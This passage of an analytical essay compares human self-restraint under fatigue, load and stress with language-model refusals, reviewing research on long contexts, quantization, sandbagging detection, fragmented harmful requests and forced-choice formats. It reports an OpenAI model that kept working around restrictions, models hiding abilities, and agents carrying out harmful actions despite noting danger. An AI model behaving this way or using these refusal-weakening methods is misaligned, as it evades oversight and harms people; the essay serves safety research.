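The evidence on sleep is better, though less tidy than one might expect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of the Effect of Sleep Deprivation on Response Inhibition*, gave 52 students the stop-signal task once after normal sleep and once after 24 hours awake. On average, the students took longer to stop after the sleepless night. A military study, *Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance*, also found slower stopping during a night without sleep, along with worse vigilance and multitasking.

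A 2026 review of brain recordings, *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, concludes that lack of sleep impairs inhibitory control. The most consistent sign is a weaker electrical response late in the process of stopping. An earlier response, which researchers associate with detecting conflict, was weaker in some studies but only slower or unchanged in others.

Shorter or milder sleep loss often has no measurable effect. In *Executive functioning is preserved in healthy young adults under acute sleep restriction*, people who had slept less made no more errors on a go/no-go task and did no worse on a Stroop task. But they didn't report feeling sleepier than the control group, so this was a weak test. *The effects of sleep restriction and time of day on food-specific impulsivity* cites meta-analyses that found large effects of insufficient sleep on inhibition, but found no effect on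 its own go/no-go task.

In *Tired and out of control?*, Nieuwenhuys, Wadsley and colleagues (2024) gave 24 people the chance to sleep for 0, 2, 4 or 8 hours on different nights. The next morning, the participants watched two bars rise on a screen and lifted a finger of each hand to stop the bars at a line. Sometimes one or both bars stopped early, and participants had to hold back the matching finger or fingers. After two hours of sleep or less, they were slower to hold back one finger while still moving the other. The evidence was inconclusive for holding back both fingers. Four hours of sleep had no clear effect on either.

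With no sleep, participants also made more errors on trials that required no stopping. Their ordinary response times didn't change, so Nieuwenhuys and colleagues suspect that participants sometimes missed the cue to respond. Such lapses could account for some of the slower stopping in other studies too. Zhao and colleagues used a version of the integration method, in which trigger failures, where the stopping process never starts, lengthen the estimated stopping time.

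The evidence still suggests that a night without sleep usually makes people worse at stopping themselves and at paying attention. An hour of demanding mental work might have a similar effect. A few minutes of self-control probably has little or no effect on later self-control. None of these experiments clearly shows restraint failing while other abilities remain intact, which is the pattern that would make human fatigue a useful guide to models.

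### What changes during a long conversation

As a conversation with a language model goes on, the model processes more text, which changes its activations but not its weights. Any effect of that text disappears as soon as the user opens a new conversation, with no rest needed, unless the product carries some of the text over.

For a model, a long conversation is closer to an unusual kind of input than to wear and tear. If someone pastes all 300 messages of another user's conversation into a fresh copy of the same model, the copy will respond in much the same way as the original because it has the same text to process, even though it did none of the earlier work. A person, by contrast, doesn't become exhausted by reading about someone else's exhausting day. A model may handle a long conversation badly because its safety training contained few examples that long.

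OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline when the user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages may give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI gives no failure rates and doesn't compare the safeguards with the model's other abilities, which may also get worse in long conversations.

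Failure rates would matter because a long conversation also gives a model more opportunities to fail. If each reply has an independent probability p of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one failure in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reply has a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over two replies and about 63% over 200, even if the safeguards never weaken. To show that they do weaken, researchers would need to find that the 200th reply is more likely to fail than the second when both answer equally risky requests.

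OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that an update made safe responses in long, difficult test conversations 50% more common when the danger was suicide or self-harm, and 16% more common when the user might hurt someone else. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The update mainly trains the model to recognise danger that becomes clear only over several messages. A request may look innocent by itself but not after what the user wrote an hour earlier. Missing that connection is something like a trigger failure. In the hotline example, by contrast, the model recognised the danger at first and responded correctly. OpenAI also began carrying short notes about serious safety concerns from one conversation into later ones.

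### A model that keeps going

Models that work alone for hours or days can fail through persistence, the opposite of fatigue. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks and tried out internally. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it and sometimes found one. OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and later restored limited access.

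A tired person usually tries less hard, whereas the model in this case caused trouble by persisting. Its competence contributed, because a less capable model would have found fewer ways around the restrictions. The number of attempts matters for the same reason as the number of replies in a conversation. A model that tries 500 times has many more chances to do something it shouldn't than one that gives up after three.

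OpenAI did find that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model followed them for longer. This is the best evidence from OpenAI's three accounts that length itself weakens restraint. It also suggests that the weakness is a gap in training that developers can at least partly close.

### Refusals and competence at 200,000 tokens

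Researchers can test whether longer prompts weaken refusals more than they weaken other abilities by measuring both in the same models. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Refusals Fail* with agents that use software tools. They took harmful tasks and matching harmless ones from an existing benchmark and added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material to the prompts. They chose the easiest version of each task, which has detailed instructions, so that the models could do it when there was no extra text.

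The table gives approximate results when the extra text consisted of random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from 80% to somewhere between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 points |
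| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable at first, not tested beyond 10,000 tokens |

(The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects an inconsistency in the paper, whose abstract gives 10% and whose results describe a fall by half.)

Under the dissociation test, restraint has failed by itself only if refusals fall but performance on harmless tasks does not. Neither of the models with large changes meets this condition. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but it also became unable to do the harmless tasks, so general deterioration is enough to explain its behaviour. Its scores on the harmful tasks also fell sharply, so refusing less did not make it more useful to a criminal.

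GPT-4.1-nano refused more as it became less competent. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than its safety training caused many of these refusals. A model that can no longer follow the task might respond that it can't help, which a grader could easily count as a refusal. The model refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, but its performance continued to decline.

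DeepSeek-V3.1 comes closest to the pattern of failing restraint. With up to 50,000 added tokens, it refused less often and scored higher on the harmful tasks. Its performance on harmless tasks suffered little even at greater lengths. But the change was small, and its refusals increased again as it approached its limit.

GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast deteriorated more slowly when the researchers put the extra text before the task instead of after it, although the total length was the same. This is evidence against length as the main cause, because if processing a lot of text tired the models, its position shouldn't matter. Hadeliya and colleagues think that the models have difficulty using instructions that are far back in the text. The content of the extra text also mattered, which is an effect of load rather than length.

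The experiment also doesn't test whether hours of ordinary dialogue would make models refuse less often. Nobody argued with the models or kept repeating a request, and random tokens are rare in ordinary use. The experiment does show that very long inputs make refusal rates unpredictable.

### Noise and hidden ability

A model with small errors in its weights is a closer match for a degraded system. People often introduce such errors on purpose by quantizing a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to make the model smaller. In a 4-bit copy, each weight can take only one of 16 values, so nearly all the weights are slightly wrong. Researchers can also add random noise directly to the weights or activations.

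If restraint is more delicate than competence, a little noise should remove the restraint and leave the competence usable. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) found something like this in models that had been prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag, meaning to do badly on tests. Adding random noise to the weights could considerably improve these models' scores, whereas it generally lowered the scores of ordinary models.

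Random guessing alone can produce a large improvement in score. On a test with four options per question, a model that avoids the right answer might score 5%, and noise strong enough to make it answer at random would raise that to 25%. Only a score clearly above 25% would show that the noise had uncovered an ability.

An above-chance improvement is still good evidence of suppression, because random noise, unlike retraining, can't teach the model the answers. But to hide an ability, a model must give answers that look like genuine mistakes, and whatever produces them may be easier to disrupt than an ordinary refusal.

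### Whether refusal fails before competence

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters in several ways. They then measured its average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks and how often it fulfilled harmful requests.

| Disturbance | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% |
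| Weakest noise in the weights | 64.9% | 14.7% |
| Strongest noise in the weights | 59.9% | 16.7% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 65.3% | 21.0% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 56.0% | 25.7% |
| Strongest noise in the activations | 51.8% | 23.3% |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits doubled the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, while the model kept about 96% of its accuracy. This is close to what we would expect if only refusal had failed. Refusal changed by about 10 points and accuracy by 2.5, but the two percentages measure different things, so we can't conclude that refusal was four times as fragile. Still, the loss of accuracy was so small that general deterioration is unlikely to explain the increase in harmful responses.

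Heavier disturbance also impairs the model's competence. With the strongest noise in the activations, a second automatic grader marked 62.7% of the replies as unsafe, but the first grader judged that only 23.3% fulfilled the request. In many of the other replies, the model may have complied but given a useless answer.

Training also affects how much disturbance a model's safety can survive. After Liu and colleagues gave the same model another 100 steps of safety training, its 4-bit copy fulfilled 9.0% of harmful requests instead of 21.0%, but accuracy fell by about 2.6 points. A short additional stage of training, which tested the model under small random changes to its weights, further reduced harmful replies under most kinds of disturbance.

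Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, studied a wider range of models, with 45 compressed copies of six originals. In nine copies, the quality of ordinary answers stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points, with drops ranging from about 12 to 68. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods of 4-bit compression. None of the mildly compressed copies, with five or more bits per weight, showed this pattern.

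So refusal sometimes fails before competence, but in most of these copies it did not, and in some of those both failed together. The nine cases are also less clear-cut than they look, because Kadadekar measured quality mainly by how closely an answer's meaning matched a reference answer. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model refused 68 points less often while its quality score rose by more than 8 points. Compression is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so the measure may not track competence very well.

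The direction that influences refusal had hardly moved in the compressed models. Its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every copy where Kadadekar measured it. The change was easier to see in the text, where copies that refused less also tended to replace their stock opening phrases with longer, more varied ones. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. A small error that changes those tokens can change the whole reply, even if the rest of the network works much as before.

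### Random damage and particular errors

A 4-bit copy contains one pattern of errors, and another pattern of the same size might have a different effect. If refusal were more fragile than competence, random errors of that size should weaken refusal on average. Kaya (2026) tested this with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

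If W is the original weight and E is the error from rounding it, the 4-bit copy uses W + E. Kaya also built copies with

W + aE

for several values of a. If W is 0.37 and rounding makes it 0.40, E is 0.03. Setting a to ½ gives 0.385, and setting it to −1 gives 0.34, a mirror image of the real error. For comparison, Kaya made other copies by shuffling the errors among nearby weights or replacing them with random noise of the same size.

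Two of the three models changed, in opposite directions. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. An automatic judge gave these labels; Kaya's own labels implied a larger increase, of about 19 points, but with wide uncertainty. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no reliable change.

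The random errors had almost no effect on average (+0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B). Individual copies with random errors moved by up to about 7 points, some up and others down. The effect of the real error grew roughly in proportion to a. The estimated effects for the mirror-image copies were in the opposite direction, though neither estimate was reliable by itself.

In Kaya's models, the particular errors determined whether refusals increased or decreased. No one has found that sleep loss works this way, making some people reliably better at stopping and others worse depending on the exact pattern of their tiredness. Larger disturbances may reduce safety more consistently, since Liu and colleagues' random noise produced more harmful replies as it got stronger. Kaya cites a 2024 study led by ShengYun Peng, which found that random changes to a model's weights leave its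 average safety intact as long as they stay within a certain range.

Kaya also cites work by Razan and Shivam in which the refusals that failed under 4-bit rounding were the weakest in the original model. That result can be explained without a separate restraining process that tires or breaks. If a model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply, any slight change can tip it either way, but the same change won't overturn a firm refusal.

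Ordinary quality checks are therefore not enough for someone who runs a compressed model. With only half of the real rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but it had already become more cautious, with compliance down 5.8 points. Several of Kadadekar's copies would have passed a similar check even though they had stopped refusing most of the requests they used to refuse.

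## Load: when attention is taken up by something else

A well-rested person can still lose her restraint because she is busy. The woman at dinner may ignore her phone during an easy conversation but pick it up while working out how to split the bill. Psychologists use the term cognitive load for the demand a task makes on attention and on working memory, which holds the few things someone is keeping in mind, such as a running total. Load should be easier than fatigue to compare between people and language models, since it depends on the task and not on a body that gets tired.

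### Keeping the goal in mind

The usual explanation is that load weakens restraint because a person has to remember to hold back. If another task pushes that goal out of working memory, the habit takes over. *A Hierarchical Model of Inhibitory Control* (Tiego, Testa and colleagues, 2018) tested part of this idea with 136 children aged 11 and 12. Working-memory capacity partly predicted how well the children could stop a response and ignore distractions. The two abilities were unrelated once the researchers controlled for working-memory capacity. This fits the explanation, but the study compared children with one another, so it can't show that filling a child's working memory would weaken her restraint.

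Other researchers have given people something to remember during a flanker task, in which people see several arrows and only the direction of the middle one matters. Kim, Wittenberg and Nam (2017) review the conflicting results in *Behavioral and Neural Correlates of Executive Function*. Lavie and colleagues found that people were worse at ignoring the outer arrows while remembering other items. Woodman and Luck found little or no effect of load. Scharinger and colleagues found that people did better under a heavier load, perhaps because a demanding memory task makes them more attentive in general.

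Kim and colleagues then had 20 people alternate between arrows and letters. Depending on the condition, participants had to spot one fixed letter, a letter matching the previous one, or a letter matching the one two back. The memory task affected speed and accuracy on the arrows, and its effect depended on the person's working-memory capacity. Differences in capacity might explain some of the disagreement, but 20 people are too few to settle it. We therefore can't safely assume that every extra load weakens human inhibition.

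### When the decision to stop is hard

Load can come from the stopping rule as well as from a second task. Verbruggen and Logan made the rule harder in the four experiments of *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*, with 192 participants. In the first, people pressed a key to report whether a digit was above or below 5. On a quarter of trials, a coloured shape appeared beside the digit. They had to ignore it unless it matched a cue such as "RED CIRCLE", in which case they had to cancel their response and report the shape's position instead. For half the participants, the same shape always meant stop. For the others, the rule changed every four trials in the first two experiments and on every trial in the last two.

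The race model predicts that responses that escape the stop process will be faster than ordinary ones. They were 43 ms faster when the rule was constant but 7 ms slower when it changed. Shapes that people were supposed to ignore also delayed their responses to the digit, by 93 ms with a constant rule and 130 ms with a changing one.

Verbruggen and Logan conclude that the decision about the shape and the response to the digit share a limited capacity, so each slows the other. Suppose a response normally takes 500 ms and the shape appears after 250 ms. If deciding what the shape means takes 200 ms and uses half the capacity, the response makes only 100 ms of progress during the decision and finishes at 600 ms.

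Verbruggen and Logan did not calculate stopping times, because the usual estimate assumes that going and stopping are independent, and that assumption fails if they share capacity. They think the race model still works for most simple stop-signal tasks. Someone prepared to stop whenever she hears a tone has almost nothing to decide, so stopping may be what they call a "prepared reflex". Other researchers have found that a harder go task or an extra task does little to slow this kind of stopping. The problem with the independence assumption arises when a person must work out whether the signal applies.

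Memory seems to be part of that difficulty. The changing rule was more disruptive in the first two experiments, where people had to remember a cue given in words, than in the last two, where the rule changed more often but people saw the actual pattern at the start of each trial.

If language models behaved similarly, load would have little effect on refusals of openly harmful requests, because safety training includes many examples of such refusals. Refusals would be less reliable under load when the model had to work out that a request was harmful.

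### Trying not to think of something

According to psychologist Daniel Wegner's ironic process theory, someone trying not to think of a white bear looks for other things to think about, which takes effort. She also keeps checking whether the bear has come to mind, which takes much less effort but requires some idea of what she is checking for. The theory predicts that load disrupts the search more than the checking, so she may think of the bear more often than if she had never tried to avoid it.

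*Don't Think of the White Bear* reports an effect like this in language models. The researchers told nine models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text as the load, and measured the word's probability p. Their measure of rebound is

log₂ p(after this much text) − average log₂ p(after the most text).

If p is 1/64 just after the instruction and averages 1/1,024 after the longest texts, the rebound is −6 − (−10) = 4 bits. But the measure is always about zero at the heaviest load, so it can't detect a rebound that is strongest there. According to the abstract, longer texts intensify the effect, but in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and text type, it had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the load range. A simpler explanation is that a model is more likely to produce a word it has just read than one it read a thousand tokens ago.

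*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* makes a better comparison, between forbidding a concept and requesting it. The strong form of the ironic effect requires a forbidden concept to be more active than a requested one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probe score was 0.77 when the prompt requested the concept, 0.55 when it forbade the concept by describing it, and 0.14 when it left the concept out. Two other models showed the same order. A few attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) responded more to forbidden concepts than to requested ones, but the strong effect did not appear consistently. The experiment also added no load, so it did not test the condition in which Wegner's theory predicts the largest effect.

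The study reports that models never named a concept they had been told to avoid, but its analysis excluded replies that named it. In the main condition, 375 of 408 replies remain. If the researchers excluded the other 33 for naming the concept, models named it in about 8% of replies, only slightly below the 10% for prompts that didn't mention the concept.

Finding that the model represents a concept is also weaker evidence of monitoring in an ordinary refusal. The user's request names the subject, so the model would represent it whether or not anything was checking for it.

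### What could count as load for a model

Researchers haven't agreed on what in a model corresponds to working memory, and the amount of text it has to process is a poor measure of load. In Hadeliya and colleagues' long-context tests, agents deteriorated at different rates depending on where the extra text was placed, even when its length stayed the same. Load is better defined as the extra work a model must do to reach the same answer. Researchers can increase it by presenting a problem less clearly, or by making the model infer that a request is harmful instead of stating the harm outright.

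*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) takes the first approach. It distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the problem itself, from extraneous load, which comes from how the problem is presented. Its benchmark, CogLoadBench, keeps a problem the same while varying one of five things: the number of distracting problems, their similarity to the target, a competing task, the order of the statements, and whether the model must infer a detail. The table gives the average accuracy of five open-weight models before and after some of these changes.

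| Change to the prompt | Word problems | Chains of reasoning | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model must also remember three words | 88.3% → 88.5% | 97.2% → 95.9% | 45.0% → 38.5% |
| The statements of all the problems are shuffled together | 89.5% → 55.1% | 97.9% → 83.7% | 49.7% → 18.5% |
| The model must infer one detail | 88.9% → 81.0% | 91.3% → 54.4% | 48.6% → 37.3% |

The memory task most resembles the load in human experiments, and it did the least harm. This makes sense, because the three words stay in the prompt, where the model can still access them. Having to infer a detail did much more harm, especially in chains of reasoning.

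Gupta and colleagues also devised an Extraneous Load Score, which ranges from 0 to 1. A small network, trained on matched pairs of prompts, computes it from 30 measurements of a model's activations as the model reads a prompt. For the four kinds of load other than the number of distracting problems, a high-load prompt scored above a low-load one about 91% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking prompts by length was right only 57% of the time. Making the problems themselves harder greatly reduced accuracy but barely changed the score.

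However, the score did not transfer well to every new kind of load. When the researchers trained it without similar distractors, competing tasks or missing details, it detected the omitted kind barely better than chance. Load in a model therefore seems to be several different conditions, whereas psychologists often assume that people have a single limited capacity. CogLoadBench tests reasoning, not refusal, but researchers could use the score to check whether a model becomes less likely to refuse the same request as its load increases.

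### Harm the model has to infer

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, come closest to testing refusal under load. They presented each of 100 harmful requests either in full or as incomplete pieces that revealed its aim only when combined. The final question was neutral in both cases. The table shows the average share of safe replies from 15 models, with and without unrelated text around the pieces. A reply counts as safe unless it fully carries out the harmful aim, so some safe replies are partial answers rather than refusals.

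| How the prompt gives the harmful aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Left for the model to infer | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Most of the drop occurred without any added text, so length can't be the main cause. The models also varied widely. Without added text, GPT-5.2 replied safely to 76–92% of inferred requests, depending on how the pieces fitted together, and Gemini-2.5-flash to 7–9%.

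To check whether the models could put the pieces together, Fu and colleagues ran the same test with harmless requests. GPT-oss-20b worked out the aim 95% to 100% of the time. With the most complex arrangement and 64,000 tokens of text, it still succeeded on every harmless request, but only 40% of its replies to the harmful ones were safe. At that length, though, it handled harmless requests stated in full only 75% of the time, so its near-perfect safety on harmful requests stated in full may come partly from overlooking them.

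Two explanations remain. The model may have recognised the harm and failed to hold back, or it may have worked out the aim without recognising it as harmful. The second would be a trigger failure, in which the stopping process never starts. Fu and colleagues looked for signs of each in GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning at three levels of effort, with 16,000 tokens of text.

| Reasoning effort | Safe reply | Harm not recognised | Warned of the harm but complied |
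|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model usually failed because it didn't recognise the harm. At higher effort it recognised harm more often, which gave it more chances to go ahead despite recognising it, so the last column understates how much extra reasoning helped the model hold back. If the model recognised the harm in every case where it replied safely, then at low effort it went ahead in 74% of the cases where it recognised harm (20.3 out of 27.3), compared with 23% at medium effort and 12% at high. More reasoning therefore seems to improve both recognition and restraint. These percentages are rough, because the model may have given some safe replies without recognising the harm, and written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer.

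Fu and colleagues suggest that working out the aim and judging it may compete for a limited amount of reasoning. That would resemble the shared capacity in Verbruggen and Logan's experiments, but a model that reasons for longer also has more chances to notice the harm.

Two methods of additional safety training raised one small reasoning model's rate of safe replies to inferred requests from 34% to 82% and 55% respectively, but they also raised its rate of needless refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%. The model had apparently become more cautious in general, as well as or instead of better at recognising harm. A person in Verbruggen and Logan's task could similarly stop for every shape and then restart her response if the shape did not matter, but a user who gets a needless refusal has to ask again.

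### Answers with no room to refuse

Requiring an answer in a particular form can also make refusing harder. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared open questions with multiple-choice versions in which every option was harmful and none let the model decline. They tested 14 models on 300 questions in Chinese and English. On average, about 5% of replies to the open questions contained concrete harmful detail, compared with more than half in the multiple-choice format where the models did worst.

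The failures depended on the harmful options rather than the multiple-choice format itself. When the researchers kept the harmful questions but made the options harmless, the failure rate in four models fell from 27–71% to 0–2%, though the models still chose an option most of the time. Because harmful options give a model some of the content for its answer, these failures are weaker evidence of a hidden capability than harmful answers to open questions would be.

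Adding a fifth option, to refuse, greatly reduced harmful replies from most of the six models tested. On the English questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of harmful replies fell from 96.7% to 6.7%, and GPT-4o's from 34.3% to 1.3%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%, and the model chose to refuse just 2% of the time.

The models that improved could evidently refuse these questions. They may have recognised the harm all along but lacked an acceptable way to say no, or the word "refuse" may have prompted them to consider whether the question was harmful. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only behaviour.

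Training can correct the weakness, at least on a small scale. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 210 harmful questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones in the same format. On 60 new harmful questions, the share of harmful replies fell from 65% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless ones. An earlier attempt without the harmless examples had taught the model to refuse questions in that format whether or not they were harmful.

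### Telling the two explanations apart

Zhao and colleagues found that a model's activations contain distinct signals for harm and refusal, which offers one way to tell a failure to recognise harm from a failure to hold back. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals for three kinds of disguised request that had succeeded. Role-playing requests left the harm signal strong but weakened the refusal signal. With reworded requests, the harm signal weakened and the refusal signal stayed strong, while requests disguised as computer code weakened both. The reworded requests are hard to reconcile with a simple account of refusal as a brake, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active.

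The harm signal grew again while the model was writing its answer, most clearly for role-playing and reworded requests, but by then the model was already committed to answering. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate both signals together, during the request and the answer. Successful attacks fell to less than a quarter of their previous rate, without an increase in needless refusals. They studied disguised requests rather than load, but researchers could measure the same signals while a model pieces together a harmful aim.

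*SEAM* (2026) separates the explanations more directly by comparing a model's judgement with its actions. It tests agents that operate websites, on tasks where the harm becomes clear only from facts on different screens. The researchers also showed each model the pages from a task and asked whether to proceed. With extended reasoning, models answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of nearly identical harmless ones, yet as agents they still confirmed harmful actions. Without extended reasoning, they answered "stop" for 62–73% of the harmful tasks and 38–44% of the harmless ones. Failure to recognise harm therefore explains much more of the problem without extended reasoning than with it.

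The question may have helped the models, however, because it presented the relevant pages and asked for a judgement. Models answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when a key fact about a person was on the site record that the agent was viewing, but in only 2–14% when the fact was in an email from several screens earlier. Agents also confirmed fewer harmful actions when the fact was on the record. So a model may be able to recognise harm when asked but fail to do so while working, much as a busy person can forget a rule that she could recite if asked. The clearest failures of restraint are the runs in which an agent noted the danger in its own reasoning and confirmed the action anyway.

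A model can also notice possible harm and conclude that it isn't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines a July 2026 security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models reasoned explicitly about harm in 11–57% of the runs in which they carried out an attack. They often added that the people or systems involved were simulated. If that belief led to the attack, the model had neither overlooked the possible harm nor lacked restraint, and a stronger tendency to refuse harmful requests might not have stopped it.

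## Stress: pressure, threat and emotion

Laboratory experiments suggest that acute stress, the reaction to a brief threat or demand, may make people worse at ignoring distractions but better at stopping an action. This is more complicated than the usual account, in which the woman at dinner is more likely to pick up her phone during a quarrel.

### Two kinds of inhibition under stress

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 experiments with a total of 2,486 people. In each experiment, some participants went through a stressor, such as giving a speech to a critical panel or holding a hand in ice water. The paper measured the effect as g, a version of d corrected for small samples, where a positive value means that stress helped.

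| Ability | Average effect of stress (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Switching between rules | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Inhibition, all tasks together | −0.08 | −0.24 to 0.09 |
| Cognitive inhibition | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition | +0.30 | 0.02 to 0.57 |

If these estimates are right, a quarrel would make it harder for the woman to ignore the buzzing but easier to stop her hand. Neither of the main theories predicts exactly this. In one, stress directs attention towards its cause, which should help people ignore everything else. In the other, stress shifts control from deliberate to automatic processes, which should weaken every kind of restraint. The stress hormone cortisol doesn't explain the pattern either, since stressors that raised cortisol more did not have reliably different effects on inhibition.

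The estimate for response inhibition comes from only six experiments. Two used the Stroop task, including the only one of the six with a clear effect on its own (g = 0.61). Other researchers, such as Mücke, Ludyga and colleagues (2020) in *Association of Exercise with Inhibitory Control and Prefrontal Brain Activity*, use the Stroop task to measure cognitive inhibition. A simple weighted average of the other four is about 0.19, which is not reliably different from zero.

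### What counts as failing to stop

Dang (2017), in a commentary also called *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, raised a different objection to the classification. Four experiments used a task in which people respond to every item except one infrequent target. Shields and colleagues had counted it as a test of cognitive inhibition, but Dang argued that it is a go/no-go task. Reclassifying the four experiments as tests of response inhibition reduced the effect on response inhibition to 0.06 (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.29).

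Dang also questioned whether some of the cognitive inhibition tasks involve inhibition. In several, people simply repeated a list of digits in order, and in others they pressed a key to show where something had appeared. Without these, only four experiments remained in the category, and Dang thought two of them were doubtful.

Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original classification. Scores on the disputed task correlate with scores on tests of sustained attention but not with scores on standard tests of response inhibition. On this view, people who respond to the forbidden item have usually let their attention lapse, so their errors are more like trigger failures than slow stopping. Shields also argued that repeating digits depends mostly on resisting distraction.

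In a reanalysis, stress had an effect of −0.29 on the disputed task, similar to its effect on the other cognitive inhibition tasks (−0.18) and unlike its effect on response inhibition (+0.30). This supports classifying the task as cognitive inhibition, but the argument is partly circular because the two researchers disagree about how stress affects each kind of inhibition. The earlier correlations are better evidence because they don't depend on stress.

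Shields nevertheless agreed with Dang that the effect of stress on inhibition remains unsettled. A year later, in *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*, Shields and Yonelinas (2018) replied to another critique and acknowledged the limits of combining such different measures.

### Experiments that point both ways

Only one of the six experiments used the stop-signal task, the best-known stopping test. In *Stress-induced enhancement of response inhibition depends on mineralocorticoid receptor activation*, Schwabe, Höffken and colleagues (2013) divided 72 students into four groups of 18. Two groups held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while an unfriendly experimenter watched and filmed them, and the other two used warm water. Everyone did the stop-signal task half an hour later.

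Among the 36 people who had taken a placebo beforehand, the ice-water group, who were stressed, stopped faster than the warm-water group (p = 0.01). Stress made no difference to stopping times in the two groups who had taken a drug that blocks one type of cortisol receptor. But the direct test of whether the drug changed the effect of stress just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.058), so the paper's title claims more than its data firmly support. Shields and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of stress on response inhibition.

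*Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions* (Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite with 40 people and the Stroop task. Half did rapid sums for about 20 minutes, with an unpleasant noise after each mistake, while the others relaxed. When the word and the colour conflicted, the stressed group made 33 mistakes on average and the relaxed group 17. The difference, 5.7 standard deviations, is implausibly large, although the researchers looked for outliers and found none.

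The stressed group was also much worse at naming the colours of plain rectangles, which have no word to ignore. Conflicting words led to about 11 more mistakes than rectangles in the stressed group and 12 more in the relaxed group. Even if we accept the numbers, they show a general decline in performance, with no extra loss of inhibition.

Mücke and colleagues tested 42 male students before and after a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a panel. Stress had no reliable effect on Stroop interference. However, everyone did the task first without stress and then under stress a week later, so practice could have hidden a decline. In *Acute stress impacts reaction times in older but not in young adults*, 50 younger and 50 older people took a flanker test, and stress lowered their overall accuracy.

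Several experiments found that stress had no overall effect on how people stopped or withheld a response. In *Influence of acute stress on response inhibition in healthy men* (2017), stress changed the electrical brain activity of 39 men doing a go/no-go task, but did not make them slower or less accurate. *Prefrontal Responses during Proactive and Reactive Inhibition Are Differentially Impacted by Stress*, a study that included women with eating disorders, found no effect of stress on stop-signal reaction time. *Behavioral phenotypes of impulsivity related to the ANKK1 gene* found no effect of a stressor on stopping.

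The effect may also depend on what a person has to resist responding to. In *Healthy women with severe early life trauma show altered neural facilitation*, stress made 46 women more likely to respond to fearful faces when they should have held back, but not to happy or neutral faces.

The human results are too mixed to support a clear prediction for language models. A model could become less restrained under stress, become more restrained or stay the same, and each outcome would match some of these experiments.

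### Stress without a body

For a model, stress could mean pressure in the task, such as deadlines, threats or repeated failure. It could also mean an internal representation of an emotion such as fear or desperation, which researchers can try to strengthen or weaken.

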